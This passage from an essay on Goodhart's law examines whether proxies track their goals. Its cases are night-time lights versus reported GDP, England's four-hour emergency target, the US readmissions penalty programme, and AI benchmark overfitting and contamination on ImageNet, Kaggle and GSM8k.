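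Lights are also much better at showing which places are richer than which are growing. In three studies of American and Chinese counties and states that Gibson and colleagues reviewed, the elasticity between places was 10 to 28 times the elasticity over time. They also recalculated the results of a 2012 study by Henderson and colleagues, which made lights popular among economists and supplied the data and basic method for Martinez's draft. The apparent fit over time (R²) fell from 0.77 to 0.21 when they excluded the effect of the year itself.

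Results also depend on the satellite and the place. Gibson, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, found that the estimated effect of expected typhoon damage on local economies in the Philippines was over 50 per cent larger with older satellite data, which Martinez uses, than with newer data. Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, found that the density of local economic activity rose roughly in proportion to light in the United States, Italy and Brazil, but much less than in proportion in Indonesia and Kenya. They conclude that researchers should ask what lights measure well, at what scale and in what kind of country, rather than whether lights are valid in general.

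Noise in the lights could produce Martinez's result, but only if it varied between countries. Fiaschi and colleagues explain how. Economic activity produces light, and researchers use the light to predict the activity. For a single location, this shrinks the estimated elasticity to the true one multiplied by (1 − κ), where κ is the share of the variation in lights that comes from noise. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.4 everywhere and nobody lies about GDP. If noise makes up a tenth of the variation in autocracies and a third in democracies, the estimated elasticities are 0.36 and 0.267. The estimate for autocracies is 35 per cent higher, which would look just like the published overstatement.

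That scenario is hypothetical, and it doesn't readily explain why the gap would appear when a country stops qualifying for aid, or why it would affect government spending but not exports. In the draft, Martinez also tested differences in income, industry, urbanization, access to electricity and statistical capacity, and none of them accounted for the gap. The pattern is good evidence that autocracies exaggerate, but the 35 per cent figure is less certain because it depends directly on the conversion from light to GDP.

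A later study, *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025), builds a similar measure for individual cities and examines how it behaves in documented cases where local GDP figures were false. This is a useful check on the measure because investigators don't rely on satellites to expose false reports. The lights have probably remained reliable because hardly anyone gains from faking them. If a national government began to promote mayors based on how bright their cities looked from space, some mayors would leave lights on to improve their chances of promotion.

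### Does GDP measure welfare?

Lights can show at most whether a country's economy grew as much as its government claims. If a government builds a floodlit stadium that nobody uses, it raises GDP without falsifying anything, and satellites record more light. The lights then match the GDP figure even though nobody is better off.

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) compared GDP per head with a broader index of welfare that combines consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality. The two were highly correlated across countries, though they often differed a good deal for individual countries. People who defend GDP as a target could cite this correlation.

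But the correlation is weak evidence of what happens when a government tries to raise GDP, because the large differences between rich and poor countries mask everything else. Suppose one standard deviation in GDP per head is a factor of about 3.3, and welfare typically differs from GDP by about 20 per cent in either direction. The correlation between their logarithms is then 0.986. If half the countries, picked at random, raise their GDP by 10 per cent through projects that benefit nobody, the correlation is still 0.986, even though all of that growth is a Goodhart failure.

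A comparison across countries also mixes the effects of GDP with those of other things that rich countries tend to have, such as clean water, and that may have made them rich. A government that pursues GDP directly may not bring about any of these. Night lights show why comparisons across places can mislead, since they rank places well but track changes over time poorly. To test GDP as a target, researchers would need to follow places where officials came under more pressure to raise it and see what happened to people's lives.

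The index is not fully independent of GDP either. Consumption is the largest part of GDP in most countries, so an error in the consumption figures could raise both. Martinez's draft found no sign that autocracies inflate private consumption, which is mildly reassuring. The index also depends on how much weight economists give to an extra year of life or an extra hour of leisure, and people who choose different weights will disagree about whether GDP has tracked welfare.

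### Asking people how they are doing

The usual alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists then don't have to choose the weights, and the answers reflect things that GDP leaves out, such as loneliness. But this measure has problems too.

Unlike GDP, the survey's scale has a maximum. A woman who answers 7 in 1990 and 7 again in 2020 may be no better off, or she may now expect more of a life she would call a 10. If her standards rose along with her circumstances, the survey would miss the improvement. It could also miss a loss if people come to expect little after living with illness or oppression for a long time. Whether this last case is a measurement error depends on whether welfare means feeling satisfied or having a good life. People in different countries may also use the numbers differently, and the preceding questions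 can affect the answer.

These faults matter most when they are correlated with the target. A government that exaggerates growth and controls the news may persuade people that the country is thriving, which could raise the satisfaction they report along with official GDP. People may also give more cheerful answers if they suspect an official will read them. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which psychologists gave the same test with different instructions, such as to tell the truth or to impress an employer. If the answers change a lot, the test is a poor guide to what people are really like. Survey researchers could similarly compare the answers people give when they believe their responses are secret with those they give when they don't.

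### Measuring without a final standard

Scientists have long trusted measures without having a perfect one to compare them with, so the regress is not fatal. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged it by touch, and they justified the thermometer by noticing that mercury expanded when things felt hotter. But different observers agreed better about the thermometer's reading than about how hot something felt, and the thermometer gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually physicists had a theory that explained why the mercury expanded, and by then they trusted the thermometer over touch. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history at length in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He calls the process epistemic iteration: each imperfect standard helps people build a better one, which they then use to correct the first.

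Lights data have improved in much the same way. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) corrected a global series to account for sensors that max out over bright cities, light that spills into neighbouring areas, and differences between satellites. In several low-income settings, the corrected series predicts local development better than the original, especially over time and at fine scales.

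But teachers and officials, unlike mercury, have a stake in the reading, so progress made before a measure becomes a target may not last. Cronbach and Meehl also describe how psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and later trusted the scale over the teachers. That may be reasonable while nobody is coaching children for the test. If schools start coaching, the only person to notice that a high-scoring child can't follow a lesson may be a teacher, whose judgement no longer counts against the score.

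Combining several checks helps if they have different weaknesses. In the earlier example of 200 measures, 40 of them good, only 43 per cent of those that passed a single check were good. If the checks' errors are independent, 69 per cent of the measures that pass two checks are good, and 87 per cent of those that pass three. However, about 11 of the 40 good measures fail at least one of the three. If the three checks always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 43 per cent even when all three agree. Cronbach and Meehl likewise give more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to successful predictions about similar ones.

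Several checks can also narrow the range of possible answers without settling on one. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which we assume is unrelated to creativity. Squaring 0.40 shows that at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical puzzle that requires creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively infer that at least 36 per cent reflects creativity. The share due to creativity would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent, and more studies could narrow that range. People who study targets could often give a similar range, for example that between a third and two-thirds of a gain is real.

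Some outcomes also leave less room for argument than others. People can debate what counts as a good education, but hardly ever whether a particular patient has died, which is why many hospital studies use deaths as an outcome. Somebody still has to decide which deaths to count and how long to follow the patients. People can also tamper with a clearly defined count, and an accurate one requires that the counters can safely report what they find. When the results of the Soviet Union's 1937 census displeased the government, it had the officials in charge executed.

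The regress also weakens claims that a proxy has failed. In the school example, a 10-point rise on the target and a 4-point rise on the check looked like inflation. The same numbers would appear if all 10 points were real and the check covered only 40 per cent of what the pupils had learned. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two measures of the same thing disagree, the fault may lie with either measure or with the researchers' idea of what they are measuring. So a gap between Texas's state test and NAEP, or between a dictator's reported GDP and night-time lights, needs as much scrutiny as an agreement. Texas teachers had the motive and the means to drill for the state test, so inflation explains at least a large part of that gap better than a fault in NAEP does.

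## Did hospital targets that seemed to work really improve patients' health?

Researchers have used death records to check two hospital targets: England's four-hour limit on stays in emergency departments, and an American programme that fines hospitals when too many patients return soon after going home. Both looked successful at first because the targeted number improved.

### The four-hour limit

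In 2000 the British government promised that by 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in an emergency department before being admitted, transferred or sent home. It later allowed exceptions, requiring hospitals to meet the limit for 98 per cent of patients from the end of 2004 and for 95 per cent from November 2010. The proxy is the share of patients who leave the department within four hours, and the goal considered here is their health. Most people also value a shorter wait in itself, even if it doesn't improve their health.

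Hospitals were under considerable pressure to meet the targets. From 2001 the government published ratings of zero to three stars for hospital trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals, and managers risked dismissal if their trusts did badly. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror". Fines were added later. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95 per cent mark in a given week lost about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, while the average payment for treating a patient was about $140.

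Hospitals reported that the share of patients spending more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted on an LSE web page, wrote that there was "no doubt" that targets and terror had worked, because waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. An earlier version of the paper divided the harms they were looking for into *effort substitution*, which means neglecting things the target doesn't measure, and *gaming*, which means making performance on the target look better than it is. Kelman and Friedman found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the distortions people had predicted for this target.

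### Trolleys, ambulances and a spike

Bevan and Hood had already collected reports of such distortions. In British Medical Association surveys, doctors said that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A related target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients who needed one, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. A study of waiting times also found a peak at four hours.

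In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may have misjudged the time or counted waits that the official figure left out. But the survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier. If patients' errors stayed about the same, some of the improvement was real.

These reports show that gaming happened, but not how much of the improvement it explains. Bevan and Hood said they didn't know, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. A hospital that had improved its care would report the same numbers as one that had neglected unmeasured patients, met the limit in ways that helped nobody, or falsified its records.

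The peak at four hours is equally ambiguous. Ambulance services had a target of reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and their response times also bunched just below it. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. If emergency departments did the same, the peak would come from false entries. But it would also appear if doctors hurried to treat patients who were about to reach four hours, which might help or harm them.

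### How a spike can reveal an effect on deaths

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), the strongest study of the target, is based on this peak. The researchers had no systematic records of waiting times from before the target, and they couldn't compare hospitals with and without it because it applied to every English hospital. They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to official death records. More than a tenth of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU.

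They first checked whether staff were inventing times. Genuine times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and the pattern of final digits implied that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid the fines, which would be odd if they could easily change the records.

Next they estimated how long patients would have stayed without the four-hour cut-off. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients leaving before three hours and after six hours and forty minutes, and used it to estimate the numbers in between. More patients left just before four hours than the curve predicted, and fewer left afterwards. From this difference they estimated that the target shortened stays by 21 minutes for patients in this interval, and by 59 minutes for those who left before four hours instead of after.

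Mortality is harder to compare because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. When the target moves some of them into the group that leaves before four hours, that group's death rate changes even if nobody's treatment changes. Gruber and colleagues call this the *composition effect*. They use *distortion effect* for any change in what happens to the patients themselves.

Suppose that without a target, 100 patients would leave in the hour before the limit, and 2 per cent of them would die within 30 days, compared with 4 per cent of those who would leave later. The target moves 50 of the later group into that hour. If leaving earlier made no difference to their health, the enlarged group of 150 would have 2 + 2 = 4 deaths, a rate of 2.67 per cent. If the actual rate is 2.3 per cent, the target has prevented about 14 per cent of the group's expected deaths.

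The real estimate was also a 14 per cent (0.4 percentage point) reduction in deaths within 30 days. After a year, the reduction was about 3 per cent, partly because many more patients had died by then. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the version published four years later, reports the same 21 minutes and 14 per cent.

False entries alone wouldn't produce this result. If staff had written 3:59 for typical patients who left at 4:20, the recorded group's death rate would have matched the rate expected from its composition.

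### Was it the shorter wait?

The target also made doctors admit more patients. Among those who left in the hour before the limit, the share admitted to a ward was 4.6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, an increase of about 12 per cent. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, which suggests that many were made to meet the time limit. The government still paid hospitals for them, and treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent.

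Kelman and Friedman did not find this sort of distortion. They studied earlier years, but the effect may also have been too diluted for them to detect. Only about a third of patients had waiting times in the range that the target affected, so a hospital's overall admission rate would have risen by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. An increase that small is easy to miss while staffing, funding and patient numbers are all changing.

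The extra admissions could also have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues looked for ways to separate their effect from that of shorter waits. The target shortened waits more for patients with more dangerous diagnoses but did not increase their admissions more than other patients', and their mortality fell most. On days when the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but waits and mortality fell by about as much as usual. Both patterns suggest that the lives were saved by shorter waits rather than extra admissions.

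The causes of death fit this explanation too. The target reduced deaths from strokes, pneumonia and other conditions in which early treatment matters, but not from cancer. A faulty comparison that made all patients look healthier would probably have shown a fall in cancer deaths as well. Nearly half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner, and most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the emergency department, which allowed patients to see a specialist earlier.

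### Assumptions behind the estimate

The calculation assumes that the patients who were moved forward were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. If doctors had hurried only the healthier ones, mortality before the limit would look too low. To check this, the researchers compared characteristics that the target could not change with their predicted values. Patients' ages and the share who had arrived by ambulance matched the prediction. Their medical histories were slightly worse than expected, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because on average only three or four patients in a department were approaching the limit at a time.

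The comparison also assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to attend to someone who had been there for three hours and fifty minutes, the harm wouldn't show up in the comparison. Gruber and colleagues found that when several patients were close to the limit, new arrivals waited longer if they were likely to need three or four hours themselves. They found no such effect for arrivals likely to leave sooner.

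No test on these records could count everyone the target might have harmed. The clock started when a patient entered the department, so time spent waiting in an ambulance outside didn't count. Patients who had operations cancelled, or who couldn't get a bed because of an unnecessary admission, might never have visited the emergency department. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that the extra admissions may have harmed such patients.

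The estimate also applies only to removing the cut-off while keeping the staff, software and working methods that hospitals had adopted to meet it. It doesn't measure how mortality changed when the target was introduced in 2004. Gruber and colleagues put the cost at roughly $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the range that British officials normally considered worth paying, but they assume that the benefit lasts only a year.

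People chose this case partly because waiting times had fallen, so it is weak evidence of how often targets succeed. But critics had also singled it out, and Gruber and colleagues could have studied it whatever its effects, because it had a sharp threshold. The penalties were severe, and emergency staff had little opportunity to falsify national death records. The evidence supports a real improvement in health for patients near the limit in 2011–13, despite some plainly wasteful behaviour. Hospitals gamed this target while it was saving lives, so gaming does not by itself show a Goodhart failure.

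### Missing the target

Waiting times later got worse. The Strategy Unit (2019), an analysis team within the National Health Service, reviewed the deterioration since 2010 and noted that people often blamed poor management in emergency departments because they had no clear explanation. The decline isn't a Goodhart failure, because the proxy itself was getting worse, and this probably harmed patients.

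NHS England, which runs the health service, began to reconsider the four-hour limit. The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean for accident* explains that medicine had changed since 2000. Some patients whom doctors would once have admitted overnight could now have longer investigations in the emergency department and go home the same day. A rule that rewards a decision within four hours could lead hospitals to admit these patients instead.

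By 2022 NHS England was planning to abolish the limit. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued against this, citing a new study of the records of more than 5 million patients in English hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived (HealthExec, *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased*). Long waits and deaths may both be more common when a hospital is overwhelmed, so the delays may not have caused all of those deaths. But the result suggests that waiting time was still related to health after more than a decade as a target.

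The limit survived in a weaker form. In January 2023 the government and NHS England set an interim goal of 76 per cent of patients leaving within four hours by March 2024. Once a patient has passed four hours, treating her at five hours instead of nine does not improve the hospital's score. Few patients were in that position when 95 per cent left in time. The same limit may therefore do less good in a hospital that often misses it than Gruber and colleagues found when most hospitals came close to meeting it.

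Other countries have tried similar limits. A study led by the University of New South Wales compared 16 Australian hospitals before and after they adopted one. Overcrowding fell, but according to Open Forum it remained unclear whether fewer patients died within 30 days. The result in England may depend on how its hospitals were run and paid.

### Fewer patients return to hospital

In the United States, about one in five Medicare patients used to return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, often because of poor care or a lack of help at home. Hospitals had little financial reason to prevent this, since Medicare paid for the second stay too. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which from October 2012 cut payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected after heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. The programme later added other conditions.

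The maximum penalty was 1 per cent of a hospital's basic Medicare inpatient payments in the first year and 3 per cent from the third. Penalised hospitals lost less than 1 per cent on average, so the threat was milder than the one English managers faced. But the cut applied to payments for all Medicare inpatients, not just those with the three conditions, and many hospitals have thin margins.

In *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) found that readmission rates for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5 per cent in 2007 to 17.8 per cent in 2015, a drop of 3.7 percentage points. Rates for other conditions, which carried no penalty, fell by 2.2 points, from 15.3 to 13.1 per cent. The fastest decline came soon after Congress passed the law that created the penalties.

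The difference looks smaller in proportional terms, as the targeted rate fell by 17 per cent and the other rate by 14 per cent. If something unrelated to the penalties had cut every rate by 15 per cent, the targeted conditions would still have shown the larger drop in percentage points because their rate started higher.

### Sicker patients, or fuller records?

These rates are *risk-adjusted*, meaning that researchers allow for how ill the patients were, based on their recorded diagnoses. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return, and 20 were expected to, based on their diagnoses. The next year, staff record more of each patient's existing illnesses, so the expected number rises to 22. Even if 20 patients return again, the adjusted rate falls from 20 to about 18 per cent.

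Ody and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found a mundane reason for such a change. Around the time the programme began, new electronic billing rules let hospitals list up to 25 diagnoses on a claim, when most claims had previously had room for only 9 or 10. Accounting for this reduced the estimated decline in readmissions for targeted conditions by 48 per cent.

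When they allowed for the different starting rates, they could no longer distinguish the decline in readmissions for targeted conditions from the declines in two comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier estimates suggested. They could not determine which from the data, because better discharge planning for heart patients might also have helped other patients.

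Ibrahim and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction After the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, attributed a larger share of the reduction, roughly 60 per cent, to changes in how hospitals recorded the severity of their patients' illnesses. Some hospitals may have changed their records to avoid penalties. But new billing forms would produce much the same pattern without anyone gaming the target, and a change that affects all hospitals equally doesn't improve any hospital's position relative to a national average.

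Hospitals could also treat a returning patient without readmitting her, either in the emergency department or "under observation", which can involve a night in a hospital bed but doesn't count as an inpatient stay. Zuckerman and colleagues found that hospitals with larger increases in observation stays did not have larger falls in readmissions. But a later study in the BMJ by Wadhera and colleagues (2019) found that total returns to hospital for the targeted conditions rose between 2012 and 2015, because emergency department visits and observation stays increased by more than readmissions fell.

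### Why the mortality studies disagree

If the penalties discouraged hospitals from readmitting patients who needed care, and more of them died at home as a result, the proxy could improve because patients who die at home can't be readmitted. Researchers therefore looked for a rise in deaths.

Wadhera and colleagues (2018) analysed about 8 million Medicare hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. Deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital increased faster than before among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Wadhera and colleagues write in their abstract that further research is needed to determine whether the programme caused this. Naked Capitalism's *Mortality, Medical Coding and the (Purported) Drop in Hospital Readmission Rates* (2019) quotes a passage that includes the same caution. Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied about 115,000 patients with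 heart failure at 416 hospitals in a quality-improvement registry. As readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent, deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent.

In June 2018, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reached the opposite conclusion: the programme had reduced readmissions without increasing mortality. The teams agreed on who had died, and much of their disagreement came from three choices about how to analyse the deaths.

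One choice was whether to count deaths from admission or from discharge. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients die within 45 days of admission, 4 in hospital and 6 after leaving. If hospitals begin sending dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, 3 may die in hospital and 7 after leaving. The death rate among patients discharged alive then rises from 6.3 to 7.2 per cent, although the same number of people die. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions. This count is less sensitive to when hospitals discharge people, so it seems the better check on whether the programme increased deaths overall.

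The researchers also had to estimate what would have happened without the programme. Deaths after discharge were already rising among patients with heart failure before 2010, so simply comparing earlier and later years would wrongly attribute an older trend to the penalties. Wadhera and colleagues found that the rise had accelerated. Khera and colleagues (2018) followed monthly rates in Medicare data and found no change in the trend for heart failure when Congress passed the law or when the penalties began. Almost all general hospitals joined the programme at the same time, so neither team had a good comparison group of hospitals outside it.

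Adjusting death rates for how sick patients were could also introduce error. MedPAC pointed out that hospitals were admitting fewer people with mild heart failure, which left a sicker group whose death rate would rise even if care stayed the same. MedPAC's adjusted mortality rates fell, but the adjustment relied on recorded diagnoses, and hospitals were recording more of them. Fuller records raise the expected numbers of both deaths and readmissions, so they could make both adjusted rates fall even though nobody falsified any deaths. Unadjusted rates avoid this error, but they make care look worse when patients are sicker.

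The registry used by Gupta and colleagues had clinical details that insurance claims lack, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, which should have made their adjustment less dependent on billing. But the hospitals had volunteered for the registry, and a before-and-after comparison of one condition couldn't rule out other changes over the same years.

In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Atul Gupta (2021), who was not part of the heart-failure team, compared hospitals that could expect larger penalties with those that could expect smaller ones. He concluded that the penalties did reduce readmissions, partly through better care and partly because hospitals became more selective about readmitting patients who returned. He did not find that they increased mortality. This is better evidence of an effect than the national trend, but it depends on the assumption that hospitals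 facing larger penalties would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest.

The programme is therefore a weak counterexample to Goodhart's law. It was prominent because it was large and its official figures had improved, and its average penalty was modest. Probably no more than about half of the reported fall in readmissions was a real effect of the programme, and part of that may reflect patients whom hospitals treated without readmitting. The evidence doesn't establish that the programme killed people or show a clear improvement in patients' health. Deaths were more informative about the English target because the four-hour cut-off let researchers compare what happened near the limit in each hospital with what the smooth curve predicted. The American programme had no such cut-off in the length of a patient's stay.

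## Have AI benchmarks and user ratings kept tracking what they were meant to measure?

AI developers compare their systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is a proxy for some broader ability, such as recognizing objects or writing software. Developers work hard to raise it because a good score attracts customers, investors and attention. Researchers can write new questions for a benchmark and see whether the top scorers still do well, whereas nobody could rerun the readmissions programme on a new set of hospitals.

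### Ten years on the same photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and for about a decade it was the main test of whether a computer could recognize what a picture shows. Researchers train a model on one set of images and score it on others it hasn't seen. This safeguard weakens when thousands of papers use the same test images, because a researcher who tries many versions of a model and keeps the top scorer is partly selecting for luck with those images. This effect of reusing a test is called *adaptive overfitting*.

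The amount of luck depends on the size of the test. Suppose 1,000 models would each recognize 75 per cent of all photographs, and their mistakes are independent. The best score among them will on average exceed 75 per cent by this much:

| Questions in the test | Luck in the top score |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 13 points |
| 1,000 | about 4 points |
| 10,000 | about 1.4 points |
| 50,000 | about 0.6 points |

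ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so picking the best of many models shouldn't alone distort the scores much. Reusing the test set can distort them more, because researchers can use what they learn about it from each score to design their next model.

To measure the harm, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test by repeating the original procedure. They again took photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them under similar instructions. Then they scored dozens of published models on 10,000 new images. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures.

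Every model did worse on the new images. On ImageNet the drop was between 11 and 14 percentage points, and the best model fell from 83 to 72 per cent, which Recht and colleagues compared to losing about five years of progress. It looks like a serious case of overfitting, but the new photographs might also have been harder. A single model's drop can't separate the two explanations. If overfitting were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning on the old images. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and better models lost slightly less. This line fitted the results:

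new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

AlexNet, the model that made neural networks popular in 2012, scored 56.5 per cent on the old images and 44.0 per cent on the new ones. The best model in the study scored 82.9 and 72.2 per cent, an improvement of 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues also made two versions of the new test using photographs that more of the workers had agreed on. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third, so a modest change in how people chose the photographs moved the scores by 14 points.

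Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy to a statistical mistake. Recht's team had tried to match the difficulty of the old images by using the share of workers who selected each photograph. With only about ten workers per photograph, some poor photographs got high shares by luck, so the new test was harder than it appeared. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points to explain. Recht's team had itself selected on a noisy measure while checking whether others had, so most of the raw drop was not evidence of a Goodhart failure.

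The study acknowledges that the line would look the same even if reusing the test had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

### A hundred and twenty contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of matching difficulty by using data from Kaggle, a website where organizations post prediction problems for contestants to solve, sometimes for prize money. Kaggle usually splits each test at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but scores on the private part determine who wins. The study compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, including one with more than 35,000.

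The scores were nearly the same. In the four largest contests scored by plain accuracy, the gap was no more than about one point, even among the top tenth of submissions. More sensitive tests found small gaps more often than chance would predict, so some mild overfitting probably occurred.

The researchers chose these contests for their popularity and scoring method, without regard to whether the scores held up, so the study is much closer to a cohort than to a list of successes. They treated five of the 34 accuracy contests as outliers because of their large gaps, but the reasons are specific and checkable. One contest hadn't split its test properly, and the other four had very small tests, including one with 90 public examples and another based on recordings from just seven people. According to the table above, luck should affect scores most when tests are small. Roelofs and colleagues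 suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

Many experts had expected worse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by the finding. Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Researchers may in effect learn little from each attempt because they notice only clear improvements, and the usual training methods may produce models too similar for their scores to differ much by luck. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews other explanations, such as that a test with many possible answers per question is harder to exploit. Another approach estimates overfitting by how much information it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test, since a short description can include few quirks of the test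 images.

Contestants were under real pressure to raise their scores, but they had poor means of cheating. They never saw the answers, and they could learn about the public part of the test only through a single number, their score. The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that scores on a large test with hidden answers can remain valid despite thousands of attempts to raise them.

### What a copy of a test can't reveal

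A new test made by the old procedure can show whether models have adapted to the original test's particular questions, but not whether the procedure was any good, because both tests would share any flaws it has.

ImageNet's labels are flawed because each photograph has only one, although many show several objects. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues kept the same photographs but had people re-examine about half of them, with five annotators for each task and the option of accepting several labels. Among the weaker half of the models they tested, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half.

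Part of the difference came from models guessing which label the original procedure would have chosen. A photograph of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30 per cent of the time in this category, but two leading models matched it 71 per cent of the time. This skill has little to do with recognizing objects, and it would presumably have helped on Recht's images too, since that test followed the original labelling method.

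The official labels date from 2012, and nobody exposed this gap with new labels until 2020. Real accuracy kept rising, though more slowly than the official score, so the gap isn't a Goodhart failure. By 2020, when the best models disagreed with the official label, annotators on average preferred the model's answer.

The evidence is less favourable to ImageNet if the goal is to recognize things in practical settings. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) trained 19 model designs, with ImageNet scores between 57 and 83 per cent, on six real-world tasks, such as identifying diseased leaves and wild animals photographed by automatic cameras. On four of the six, designs that came after VGG, a model from 2014, brought little or no improvement. Among models scoring above 70 per cent on ImageNet, ten more points on ImageNet went with gains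 of about 3 points in classifying proteins, 1 in identifying the animals and 0.1 in detecting eye damage from diabetes.

Models still had room to improve on the eye damage task when their scores stalled. The winning Kaggle entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Fang and colleagues raised their own scores by adding training data and altering the images, while newer designs didn't help. So on several practical tasks the proxy kept rising while the goal stalled, which fits the definition of a Goodhart failure. This probably happened because, as in the nail factory, early improvements helped with everything and later ones were more specific to the target. Fang and colleagues' study came nine years after VGG, although researchers in medical imaging had noticed limited gains earlier.

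### When the questions are on the internet

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers of published benchmarks, so they can memorize parts of a test without anyone intending it. This gives developers a way to raise scores that was never available to Kaggle's contestants.

GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them secret. Having seen what happened with ImageNet, they checked that the new problems weren't harder. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved slightly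 more of the new problems than the old ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Chance could explain a gap of about three points for any one model, since each test has only 1,200 to 1,300 questions, but nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign higher probability to the text of the old problems, as expected if they had been trained on it. The pattern was especially marked among some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, for which a high score was probably useful mainly for the ranking.

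The most capable models showed almost no gap. Their developers may have removed the test from the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model had no gap while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of them. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so its original score reflected real learning as well as the kind of score inflation Koretz described in schools.

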